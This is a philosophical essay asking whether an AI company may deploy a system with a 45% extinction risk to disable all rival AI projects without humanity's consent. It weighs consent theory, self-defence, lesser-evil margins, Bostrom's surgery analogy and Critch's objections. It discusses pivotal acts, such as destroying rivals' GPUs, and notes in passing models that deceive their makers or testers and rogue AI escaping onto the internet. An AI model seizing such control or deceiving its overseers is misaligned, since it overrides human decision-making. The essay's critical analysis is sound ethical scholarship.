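In 2006 Hansson set out a dilemma for anyone who wants to extend informed consent from patients to whole populations. If everyone affected by a project has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. A project that affected the whole world would face 8,000 vetoes if one person in a million objected. But without the veto, the procedure is no longer informed consent because, in a phrase Häggström quotes, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

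The dilemma does not entitle anyone to go ahead, just as being unable to get every tenant's signature does not entitle a landlord to demolish the building. Hansson concludes that informed consent is unsuitable for groups, but this leaves open what should be used instead.

Giving everyone a veto is also less absurd for a gamble with everybody's life than it is for bridges and power stations. Most people want bridges and accept that a few objectors should not be able to stop them, whereas stopping such a gamble sounds like a good use of a veto. But if the company's own figures are right, the veto would give one person a lot of power, since a single objector could leave everyone else with a 90% chance of extinction.

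Hansson's most important objection is that consent procedures invite people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have had a part in working out the alternatives. The company would presumably ask people to choose between its deployment and a 90% risk of extinction. Many might prefer a treaty, more testing or a race that had never begun, and the question leaves no room for those answers. (He also worries that nobody can say precisely who belongs to an affected group. That is much less of a problem when the group is humanity.)

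Asveld reaches a similar conclusion by comparing medicine with technology. Almost everyone wants to be healthy, so a medical consent form does not have to discuss whether health is worth pursuing. People disagree more often about whether a technology's purpose is worthwhile. Some opponents of 3G phone masts thought the existing network was good enough and called the new masts "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asking them only whether the radiation risk was acceptable would have missed their main complaint. Asveld therefore recommends a more extensive procedure for technology than for medicine, but with less power for each individual to decide the outcome.

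The philosopher Jukka Varelius, whom Häggström also cites, thinks collective consent is still workable despite Hansson's dilemma. In 2008 he argued that a veto is sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that in other cases each person's power over a decision should depend on what she has at stake. By this standard, a family that would lose its house to a new reservoir should have more say than a family that would only get a nicer view. He also thinks it would be odd if a landowner could veto the use of a field that means nothing to him when other people need it to survive.

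Under Varelius's proposal, the company would lose any special power it might claim over an extinction gamble, because everyone's life is at stake, not only its directors'. But it is unclear whether the proposal gives each person a veto, since a person who refuses may be killed by the gamble if it goes ahead, while others may die if her refusal stops it. Varelius allows that desperate circumstances such as wars and natural disasters could make a difference.

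Häggström accepts that the medical notion of consent does not fit engineering on this scale. He thinks the closest parallel in the literature is Wong's work on consent to geoengineering. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition was met. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that requiring agreement from literally everyone would be "a bit much", but that a solid majority of the world's population is the least anyone should obtain before the most momentous action in human history.

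Suppose 60% of humanity said yes. About 3.2 billion people would have refused or not answered, and the majority could not waive their claims for them, just as patients on a ward cannot vote to have another patient operated on without his consent. A majority might instead provide the kind of authority that lets a parliament tax people who voted against it, but that authority needs a separate defence. Häggström's demand works better as a minimum requirement. A company that could not persuade even half of humanity would have no right to claim that people agreed with it, and to persuade them it would have to explain its estimate in public.

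### The unconscious patient

When a patient is unconscious and bleeding to death, doctors operate without asking because they presume she would agree. Several conditions make this permissible, and the company meets almost none of them.

| What makes it permissible | The woman in the emergency room | Humanity and the company's deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The person cannot decide | She is unconscious | Most people are awake and able to answer |
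| There is no time to wait | She will die within the hour | The company expects catastrophe within a few years |
| Nobody who can speak for her is within reach | No relative or appointed proxy is there | Governments exist, though people dispute what they may decide for humanity |
| She has not refused in advance | She carries no card refusing treatment | Some people have called for a ban, and nobody has asked most of the others |
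| Almost anyone in her place would want it | Nearly everyone wants doctors to stop the bleeding | People disagree about whether they are in danger and whether this would help |
| The doctors leave her what choices they can | She can decide about further treatment when she wakes | If the system kills everyone, nobody can decide anything |

The company could reply that asking for consent would ruin the plan. If it announced that it meant to disable every rival project, its rivals would hide their work or attack first. It might also discover the danger too late to hold a vote. Both are possible, and a plan that depends on surprise does make humanity a little more like the woman in the emergency room.

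But people who expect to lose the power to choose can say beforehand what they want, as many patients do in advance directives. The public could likewise consider in advance whether a developer facing a certain kind of danger may take a certain kind of risk, without knowing the date or the technical details. A company that expects catastrophe within a few years has time to raise the question. If it stays silent until the last week, it resembles a surgeon who says nothing through months of appointments, waits until the patient collapses, and then says she can't be asked for consent because she is unconscious.

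Presuming consent is also unreliable, even when those presuming it are close to the patient. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers systematically underestimated this reluctance. A company guessing how billions of strangers would trade a chance of death against a chance of survival has much less information than those surrogates had.

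Young children and people who do not exist yet cannot give or refuse consent. About two billion of the people alive now are children, and parents normally decide for those too young to understand a treatment. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) regards the debate over whether future people's presumed consent could justify altering inherited genes as deeply confused, and he denies that informed consent gives us a reason to restrict such changes. If he is right, neither side of the AI debate can claim that future generations have consented or refused. We would have to consider their interests directly, or ask how much people alive today care about them.

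### The case for risky surgery

Bostrom gives the most detailed argument that a very dangerous gamble could be in people's interests. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day and will kill the rest of us within decades. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He does not present this as an argument from consent, but it is among the best support available for the claim that people would agree to the gamble.

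His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. One death per 1,400 person-years or so means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everybody dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching gives a longer expected life when

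(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The same calculation gives slightly different thresholds for people of different ages. The last column of the table assumes that success brings a much smaller benefit, adding only 20 years to each person's life.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk that still lengthens expected life, if success means 1,400 years | The same, if success adds 20 years |
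|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |

If the prize is 1,400 years of life, young and old can both accept an enormous risk, because 5 years and 60 years are both tiny in comparison. With a smaller prize, a 50% risk that would be a good bet for someone with 5 years left is a terrible one for someone with 60.

Unlike the argument for a pivotal act, Bostrom's calculation can favor a gamble that does not make extinction less likely. Even if the default risk of extinction were zero, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140, so this kind of argument can support creating a danger of extinction where there was none.

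The 97% is not a recommendation. Bostrom next considers how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. Launching immediately gives 700 expected years of life. Waiting about nine years cuts the risk to 32% and gives about 774, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime. When safety research makes almost no progress, waiting gains nothing, which is why the paper recommends an immediate launch in some cases with a 95% risk, as Häggström complains. In many of the more elaborate models, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

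Bostrom's analysis counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He acknowledges that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that a badly executed pause could drive AI development underground or strengthen military projects. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", though he still offers a policy slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

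Critics replied that few people would accept a 97% chance of extinction. Bostrom answered that he had meant the model to show only that a launch at that level of risk could lengthen life expectancy, not that the risk was acceptable. He also said that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct moral view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth working out.

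### What people would say if somebody asked them

Whether people would agree to the surgery depends on how they feel about risk, and expected years of life are a poor guide to that. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, though their expected lifespan would be the same. To allow for this, he uses a curve on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. The middle version of that curve, applied to plain years of life, lowers his 97% threshold only to about 93%. It also implies that a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and 103 more years of life. Some people would, but it seems doubtful that most would.

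Häggström is sure that people wouldn't accept anything like Bostrom's risks. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of living to 1,000, he thinks they would most likely dismiss the question rudely instead of naming a figure such as 95% or 1%. This is also a guess, though I think a more plausible one, and a survey could test it.

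People care about more than their own survival. Bostrom considers an old man who wants a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, but points out that a grandchild may want an earlier one to save her grandfather. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. That seems reasonable for love between living relatives, but not for a parent who wants great-grandchildren or someone who wants the world to continue, because no opposite wish obviously balances theirs. Bostrom told critics that such wishes belong in a separate analysis, and he doubts that societies care as much about the distant future as people claim. Governments do spend far more on people alive now than on posterity, although they also plan how to keep nuclear waste contained for centuries.

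Even a fairly small concern for future generations can change how long people would choose to wait. One critic proposed adjusting the waiting model so that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would drop from 32% to about 16%. More than 40% of the people now alive would die before the launch. Calculation can't settle whether the lower risk justifies those deaths, because the answer depends on how much people care about what comes after them.

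The philosophers Philip Kitcher and James Fishkin have both suggested that policy on some scientific questions should follow the decision an informed public *would* make, because the actual public cannot use what scientists know. Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, replies that such a decision is at most evidence about which policy is best. This seems right to me. Even if we could calculate what everyone would say, we would not have their consent, just as a man who correctly expects a woman to accept his proposal isn't engaged to her until she does.

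The company's appeal to hypothetical consent is weaker still, because the company has to choose the conditions under which people supposedly agree. Most people might well agree if they believed its figures and cared only about surviving, but they would refuse if they thought the default risk was 10%. Saying that people would agree if they shared the company's beliefs only restates those beliefs.

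### One operation on everybody

Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he takes as a sign of an elitist mindset. The word "consent" indeed does not appear in the paper, its notes or its appendices. In the closest passage, a footnote, Bostrom explains that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests because they may have different beliefs about the risk, care about other people, or misunderstand what is good for them. The accusation of elitism goes too far, since a paper about what would benefit people need not also settle who should decide. But consent is still relevant to Bostrom's argument because his analogy is an operation, which requires the patient's permission.

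Bostrom's analogy is a patient with heart disease who is deciding whether to have a bypass. Her choice depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she cares about distant years, whether a more skilful surgeon may become available and how much better her life would be afterwards. We leave the decision to her largely because it depends so much on what she wants. When he turns to AI, Bostrom suggests that company leaders or policymakers may choose how long to pause before deployment, so most of the people at risk would not make the decision themselves.

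Bostrom could answer that patients cannot choose separately, because the same launch happens to all of them. An 85-year-old man with cancer may want the operation tonight, while a healthy woman of 25 may want to wait for decades. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks we should perhaps give extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it. If the healthy majority refuse the launch, the man with cancer loses what may be his only chance of living.

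That is a serious drawback of refusing, and people who want a ban should admit it, but it does not give the surgeon permission. A man who will die without a new kidney may need yours more than you do, but no surgeon may take it while you refuse. The man with cancer would have every right to choose a dangerous operation that risked only his own life, but this one risks everyone else's too. His need is a good reason to look for treatments that do not endanger others, such as therapies against ageing from ordinary medical research. Bostrom agrees that an effective therapy of this kind could make it sensible to postpone superintelligence for much longer.

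Governments sometimes act for everyone's benefit without asking each person. A city chlorinates its drinking water although some residents would rather it didn't. The risk is tiny, the evidence is public, residents can vote the council out, and engineers can stop adding chlorine at any time. A benefit to everyone can reasonably take the place of individual consent under conditions like these. The company's deployment, by contrast, carries a 45% chance that its system kills everyone, on evidence that nobody outside the company has checked, and a failure could not be undone.

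A large enough benefit does not make up for the missing conditions. Suppose somebody put a drug in the world's water supply that killed a random 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person's expected lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would accept the extra two years as a defence. When a critic raised a similar comparison, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that a lottery leaves some people dead and others alive, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes. The point about equality is good, since extinction treats everyone alike. His first point helps the company less, because by deploying its system it would be doing something to people, much as the poisoner does, and not merely letting progress continue.

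## The case for acting without consent in an emergency

Nate Soares says that somebody will probably have to carry out a pivotal act. People often object that a small group should not have so much control over the future, and in 2022 he granted most of that objection. He wrote that it would be great if society were handling the problem, and that in an ideal world a competent worldwide collaboration would steer the arrival of advanced AI. Since no such collaboration exists, he concluded, the task of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be able to do it.

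He also argues that the group should end the danger but not decide the shape of the future, because he thinks it would be a tragedy for any company, nation or generation to fix its own moral opinions for good. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so. Once nobody can destroy the world with AI, the group should pass the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth, and it should not hurry that process.

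An appeal to emergency is much more attractive than a claim to rule. An adult who sees a child drowning in a pond may pull her out without anyone's permission, but the rescue does not give him the right to raise her.

But the adult at the pond does not have a 45% chance of drowning the child himself. Soares's limit protects people from having the group's opinions imposed on them if the plan works, but does nothing about the chance that the plan kills them. Nobody could enforce this promise either, since a group whose AI can disable every rival project could presumably ignore a request to hand over power. Soares relies instead on the group's character. He argues that any group able to solve alignment well enough to survive will have shown unusual competence and sanity, and that such people tend to want to give the power away. But many very competent people have wanted to keep power, and the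 company in the running case has not solved alignment, since it puts the chance that its system kills everyone at 45%.

### Defending everyone

A passer-by may use force to stop a murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a broad consensus, rejected only by strict pacifists, that killing a culpable attacker can be permissible when nothing else will save the victim. The company can describe its gamble in the same terms, arguing that other developers are about to kill everyone, that they have no right to, and that it can stop them.

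*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar, 2012) lists four conditions for justified self-defense on which philosophers generally agree. The defender must face an unjustified threat, and there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the target's. The force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it.

If the company's estimate is right, its rivals pose an unjustified threat even though they mean no harm, like a lorry driver who refuses to have his brakes checked. Philosophers call someone liable to defensive harm when he has lost his right against it, usually by creating the threat himself. They disagree about whether an honestly mistaken person can be liable, but destroying chips is a fairly mild use of force. A developer with a 90% chance of killing everyone would have little reason to object to losing its hardware.

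The farmer in Malawi, however, has threatened nobody, and neither have nearly all the other people the company's system might kill. The rivals' liability therefore cannot justify endangering them. By deploying a system with a 45% chance of killing everyone, the company itself becomes a threat to everyone, and unless it can justify the deployment, a government or even a rival may stop it by force. The company has to show that it may endanger people like the farmer before it can claim to be acting in defense.

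Its best reply is that the farmer is not an ordinary bystander, because the defence is for his sake too. Writers on humanitarian intervention have long argued about people in this position, since an army that enters a country to stop a massacre may kill some of the people it came to save. Christie (2017), in *Distributing Death in Humanitarian Interventions*, reports a proposal that people who expect to benefit from an intervention should carry more of the risk than neutral people who face no threat. *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention* argues the opposite, that expecting to benefit makes no moral difference when the benefit is protection from wrongful harm. This is understandable, since villagers who escape a massacre receive only what everybody already owed them.

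These writers mostly disagree about how to divide risk between two groups, but an extinction gamble involves only one. It is more useful to ask whether a benefit can justify exposing people to a risk they do not want. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, Joseph Bowen starts from the view that benefiting people does not ordinarily justify exposing them to a risk of harm. Many philosophers drop this rule for groups, because otherwise a few people who refuse could control whether the whole group survives. Bowen disagrees, and thinks refusal matters even when only part of the group refuses. If he is right, the farmer's improved odds help the company's case only if the farmer wants the rescue.

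### The timing and the odds

Just war theories normally add conditions to those for self-defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* lists right authority, last resort and likelihood of success among them.

The company estimates a 45% chance that its system kills everyone, a 5.5% chance that the plan fails and the original danger remains, and a 49.5% chance that the danger is gone for good. Governments have gone to war on worse odds. But a failed defence usually leaves the victim roughly where she was, as when a police marksman misses a kidnapper without hitting the hostage. If the company's plan fails, there is about a 90% chance that it does so by killing the people it was meant to protect.

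Timing is also a problem, because the law usually permits defensive force only against an imminent attack, and the company expects catastrophe within a few years. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for abolishing this requirement. If force is the only way to prevent an attack, a rule that makes the victim wait takes away her only defence. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his captive on Friday but falls asleep beside his gun on Monday. It would be absurd to tell her to wait until Friday. The company could claim to be in the same position if its system would work against rival projects today but not next year, once they had better defences.

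Unlike the captive, who is locked in a room, the company can call for help, seek legal remedies and has several years to act. A distant threat leaves time for other remedies to work and for the prediction to prove wrong, so imminence is good evidence of necessity even if it should not be a separate rule. If imminence did not matter, almost any state could defend a preventive war by forecasting that a neighbour would become dangerous. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* mentions preventive war as an implication. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence is pre-emptive, since it comes before the attack it is meant to prevent, and that hardly anyone has asked how probable the attack must be.

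### How much smaller the lesser evil must be

If the farmer is not liable and has not agreed, the company needs a **lesser-evil justification**, the claim that an act is permissible, even though it infringes rights, because it prevents a much greater harm. The standard example is diverting a runaway train that would otherwise kill five people onto a track where it will kill one.

The words "much greater" are essential to the claim. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, Jeff McMahan considers a person who can save herself from an attacker only by doing something that will also kill an innocent bystander. He thinks this is permissible only if the bystander's death is substantially less bad than the death it prevents, which it probably isn't. A one-for-one exchange is therefore not enough. Philosophers disagree about how large the margin must be, and many would require saving far more than five people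 if someone had to kill one person deliberately to do it.

The company's gamble prevents only about 1.9 expected deaths for each one it causes. Its system causes 3.6 billion expected deaths, which is 45% of 8 billion. Other developers would cause 7.2 billion without the gamble. They would still cause about 0.4 billion with it, because the plan might fail, so the gamble prevents 6.8 billion.

The next table shows how large a risk a rescuer's system may carry, depending on how much weight is given to the deaths it causes. Both columns use the company's assumption that, if its system does not kill everyone, the plan still has a 10% chance of failing and leaving the default risk in place.

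| How much a death the rescuer causes counts, compared with one it fails to prevent | Highest acceptable chance that the system kills everyone, if the default risk is 90% | The same, if the default risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 89% | 18% |
| Twice as much | 42% | 9% |
| Five times as much | 16% | 3.6% |
| Ten times as much | 8% | 1.8% |

By the company's own numbers, anyone who thinks killing people is even twice as bad as failing to save them should reject the company's plan. Yudkowsky's offer to accept anything with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people could also be unacceptable by this standard, depending on how many people a failure would kill.

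The company could object that the train is the wrong comparison, because the person on the side track gains nothing from the diversion. Most people don't require such a margin when the same person bears the harm and receives the benefit. A doctor may amputate an unconscious man's leg to save his life without first establishing that the life is worth five times as much as the leg. This is the strongest point in the company's favour, since by the company's figures the gamble does improve most people's odds. But the doctor can use the lower standard only because he may presume the patient's consent, and the company has no right to presume consent from humanity.

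Suppose 60% of people would accept the gamble and 40% would refuse. The 4.8 billion who accept each gain 40 percentage points in their chance of survival, or 1.92 billion expected lives in total. On Bowen's view, the company may not count any benefit to the 3.2 billion who refuse, but it must count the 45% risk it imposes on them, or 1.44 billion expected deaths. That is four lives saved for every three lost, an even worse exchange than before.

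### Waiting has victims too

Soares would find this reluctance dangerous. He accepts that giving a few people so much power is a moral hazard, but he refuses to conclude that nobody should do anything, "because then the world ends ignominiously". If the company waits and its estimate is right, somebody else's system kills 7.2 billion people in expectation, which is just as bad for them as being killed by the company's.

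In a reply to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes pivotal acts, one commenter said that people who call a policy safe may mean either that it is unlikely to *cause* a disaster or that a disaster is unlikely to *follow* it. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the commenter thought that the lack of testing did much more harm. An AI company that refuses to ever use its system might be safe only in the first sense.

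So the company must justify waiting. If it could end the danger at no risk to anyone and chose not to, it would be responsible for a terrible omission. But the table above already includes the deaths that follow from waiting, and the gamble still fails at any weight of two or more.

If the company held back, it could still publish its evidence, stop its own training runs or lend its engineers to a government. The gamble has to be better than the best of these options, as well as better than doing nothing.

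A company that has spent years racing to build AI helped create the danger, which supports its claim that it must do something. A driver who leaves his car on a hill with the handbrake off likewise has a stronger duty than anyone else to stop it. But he should damage his own car before he damages someone else's, and the company should give up its own project, and the profits it hoped for, before it risks other people's lives.

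### Showing people the evidence

Critch mainly attacks the claim that force is necessary. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he sets out an argument he had heard from dozens of people. It holds that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct, and that if the first group to build a safe AI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. It concludes that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the two premises, except that he would say "the world", not "the group", lets the other projects continue. He denies that the conclusion follows.

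His reason is that the company does not have to do everything itself. Before it has an AI powerful enough to disable its rivals, it will probably have built other surprising things. The company can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

Whether the company should try this first depends on how likely it is to work and how much harm a delay would do. Suppose the company spends a year presenting its evidence to governments. If it convinces them, they stop the race and the risk of extinction falls to 10%. Otherwise, the company can still take its gamble. The table shows how likely the company must be to convince them for the total risk to be below the 50% risk of gambling today.

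| Chance that a rival's AI kills everyone during the year | Gamble risk if governments do not listen | Chance of persuading governments at which asking first becomes safer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% | 31% |
| 5% | 70% | 38% |
| 20% | 70% | 54% |

In the first row, even someone who is 90% sure that governments will ignore the warning should give it. The last two rows allow for the possibility that asking alerts rivals to the plan and lets them protect themselves against it. A company that expects to lose the advantage of surprise, and thinks a rival is only months from disaster, could reasonably doubt that it should ask. But it could show what its system can do and explain why it is afraid, without revealing a plan to disable anyone.

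A commenter on Critch's post thought that his biggest disagreement with the people he was criticising was over whether evidence would move anyone. Those who favour pivotal acts picture a world like ours, in which they worry about extinction and most institutions do not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is useless if they cannot make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter wrote. On this account, the people Critch criticises have made no error of logic and are just much more pessimistic than he is about persuading institutions.

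Another commenter was more hopeful about the same problem, arguing that a shock can change politicians' priorities, even if it doesn't make them smarter, and that people who have prepared can then get a lot done. A company that had met everyone at the US drug regulator and lined up its factories and trial designs before COVID-19 would have won approval far faster. By that reasoning, an AI company that cannot persuade any government in its final months may be solely responsible for that failure, because it did not prepare earlier.

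Events since 2022 have given some support to both the pessimists and Critch. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), who set out a detailed plan for a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. But MIRI, where pessimism about persuading governments was once normal, now says that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It cites Coxon's resignation, a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, and calls from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. These developments don't show that governments will stop anybody, but they make it hard to claim that the chance of persuading them is below 7%.

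The condition of last resort is hard to apply because nobody can name the exact moment when persuasion has failed. By the time a company is certain that governments will not act, it may be too late to act itself. But arms control sometimes moves quickly by the standards of diplomacy. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed the convention in 1972. A company that expects catastrophe in five years cannot dismiss a four-year process without trying it, though one that expects catastrophe in one year has a better excuse.

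### Who acts, and what the plan does to everyone else

Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible nation builds one unsafely. One way would be non-nuclear devices that give off an electromagnetic pulse. But he objects to AI companies preparing to do this themselves. An attack on other people's property is frightening in itself, and having an advanced AI carry it out adds the danger that the AI is deceiving its makers.

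He also thinks that intending such an act does damage long before anyone attempts it. The company has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and these people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the team grows, they may also come to distrust each other. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down. Staff who leave will tell other companies about the plan, and those companies will fear for their property and even their physical safety. They will then race harder and take more risks.

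If this is right, a company that keeps a pivotal act in reserve for an emergency makes the emergency more likely. The plan could then be causing part of the 90% default risk that seems to justify it. Critch gives no cases in which this has happened, and in 2022 he believed that the leading AI companies did not have such intentions, so his account is a prediction about how people would behave. The prediction is believable, because most firms would be alarmed to learn that a competitor was preparing to break into their data centres.

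One of Critch's readers warned that if people come to treat pivotal acts as shameful to discuss, humanity will be unprepared should one turn out to be necessary. The same reader denied that the idea appeals only to people desperate enough to try anything, and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. That comparison answers the charge of recklessness only if the person acting has good reason to think the act will work, and a company that sees a 45% chance of its act killing everyone does not. The point about open discussion is stronger. It is also compatible with what Critch wants, because a plan that people have debated in public is no longer one company's secret.

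### Many actors instead of one

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, Critch agrees that humanity has to change course, but he wants many people and institutions to each carry out part of the change. He calls this a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts in their own jurisdictions.

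Critch thinks the shared version is safer because it changes the world in pieces instead of all at once. It also gives nobody a reason to fear that one laboratory is about to seize control. He admits that coordinating so many actors would be very hard, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking who would run the world dictatorship that operated the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He had chosen burning all the GPUs as his example to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he thought Critch's alternative sounded milder only because it was vaguer.

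He is right that sharing the work still involves force. A country that refused to admit the inspectors would face coercion under either plan, and it would care little that forty governments had signed the order. Sharing the work also doesn't make a bad detector accurate, and a commenter pointed out that each false alarm could mean an attack on somebody's equipment, possibly in another country. But the number of actors matters morally in other ways. If the emitters in one country malfunction, the others can leave theirs switched off. Each government can refuse its part, and its citizens can see what it is doing and object. The company's deployment happens only once and affects everybody, and no one else has a chance to refuse it.

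Which plan is better may depend on whether any pivotal process could work in time. If none could, there is little benefit in choosing a process because its failure would be safer. One of Critch's readers said that this is why people who are very sure of doom may favour acts that make the outcome more variable, while slightly more optimistic people see little appeal in them. By the reasoning in the table above, if the default risk is 90%, even a process that is unlikely to work is worth trying, as long as the attempt leaves time for other options.

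### What judges have allowed

English judges considered a killing out of necessity in *R v Dudley and Stephens*. In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, and four men escaped in an open boat with almost no food. On the twentieth day the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was seventeen and very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to it, but the fourth man had not. The three survivors ate the body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later.

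The jury found that the men would probably have died without this food and that Parker would probably have died before them. The court accepted that killing one person had probably saved three, but still held Dudley and Stephens guilty of murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and objected that the defence would leave the decision to the man who benefited from it. The Crown commuted their death sentence to six months in prison, which is roughly what one would expect if the killing was partly excusable but not justified.

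The case counts against any company that would decide for itself that other people's deaths were necessary. The parallel is imperfect, because Dudley killed Parker to use his body, and nobody was trying to save Parker. The company's plan does not require anyone's death, and the company hopes to save the people it endangers.

A later English case comes closer. In 2000 the Court of Appeal ruled on conjoined twins it called Jodie and Mary. Mary depended on Jodie's heart and lungs. Doctors expected both girls to die within months unless they were separated, but the operation would save Jodie and kill Mary at once. Their parents refused permission, but the judges allowed it. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, which he said required that the act prevent an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than reasonably necessary, and do no harm out of proportion to the harm avoided.

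So English law does not always forbid killing an innocent person who cannot consent when everyone involved would otherwise die. But Mary was going to die soon whatever anyone did, whereas the company would risk the lives of billions of people who have some chance of surviving if it did not act. The hospital also asked a court before operating instead of relying on its own opinion, and the judges heard the parents' objections before deciding.

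The International Court of Justice faced the question on a larger scale in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this central finding, which passed on the president's casting vote.

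A defender of the company might argue that if the court would not rule out nuclear weapons to save one state, it seems strange to rule out a dangerous AI to save all of them. But the court left that question open without permitting the weapons' use. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph did so because they thought the weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. The court also held that any self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. The right it was discussing belongs to states that suffer an armed attack, and a foreign company training a reckless model has not, on any ordinary reading, launched one.

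Human rights law adds another limit. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the test of proportionality to deaths caused by AI and concludes that no aim, including medical research and national defence, could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction. This is a good argument against a company that builds dangerous AI to cure diseases. It is less decisive against a rescuer who aims to prevent the same extinction. States also have a duty to protect their people's lives, as well as a duty not to take them.

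Mohammed Bedjaoui, the president whose vote decided the 1996 opinion, wrote in his own declaration that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above all else, particularly the survival of mankind. A government would be doing that if it took the company's gamble to save its own country from a rival's AI when its people could have survived in some safer way. A government that took the gamble to save mankind would have the right aim, but it would still impose a 45% chance of death on the people of every neutral country, though none of those countries had attacked it.

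## Whether one party's own estimate can justify the act

The company's case rests on two of its own estimates. Its plan raises humanity's chance of survival if the default risk is 90%, but is a catastrophe if that risk is 10%. So we need to ask whose estimates should be used to judge the plan.

### Facts, evidence and belief

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that "wrong" has several senses, because people often have to act without knowing the relevant facts. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates his distinction with somebody who takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun. The candy contains a deadly poison, which the thief does not know, so the theft saves the baby's life. There are three ways to judge it:

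1. In the **fact-relative** sense, an act is wrong if it would be wrong for somebody who knew all the morally relevant facts. The theft was not wrong in this sense, because it saved a life.
2. In the **belief-relative** sense, an act is wrong if it would be wrong supposing the person's own beliefs were true. The thief believed the candy was harmless, so the theft was wrong.
3. In the **evidence-relative** sense, an act is wrong if it would be wrong supposing the truth were whatever the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe. If the wrapper says "poisonous to infants" and the thief never read it, taking the candy was right.

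Belief-relative permission is very easy to get. A man who sincerely believes that vaccines will kill every child in the country has belief-relative permission to burn down the clinics, but his sincerity gives nobody else a reason to tolerate the arson.

Fact-relative permission would depend on whether a rival really was going to kill everyone, which nobody can know in time. The most we can require of the company beforehand is that it have **evidence-relative permission**, which depends on what the available evidence supports, not on what the company believes.

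The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available from the evidence available *to the person acting*, and for an AI company the two may differ greatly. If its engineers have watched an unreleased model deceive its testers for weeks, their estimate might have better support than anyone else's. But they can share the test results, and until they do, outsiders know only that a company with a lot to gain has reported a high estimate of the risk.

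The article also doubts that we can say what somebody ought to do "given only" one fact. A promise normally binds you, but not if somebody forced you to make it, so a promise alone never settles what you ought to do. Likewise, a default risk of 90% cannot make the gamble right if governments are about to sign a treaty or a safer version of the plan exists.

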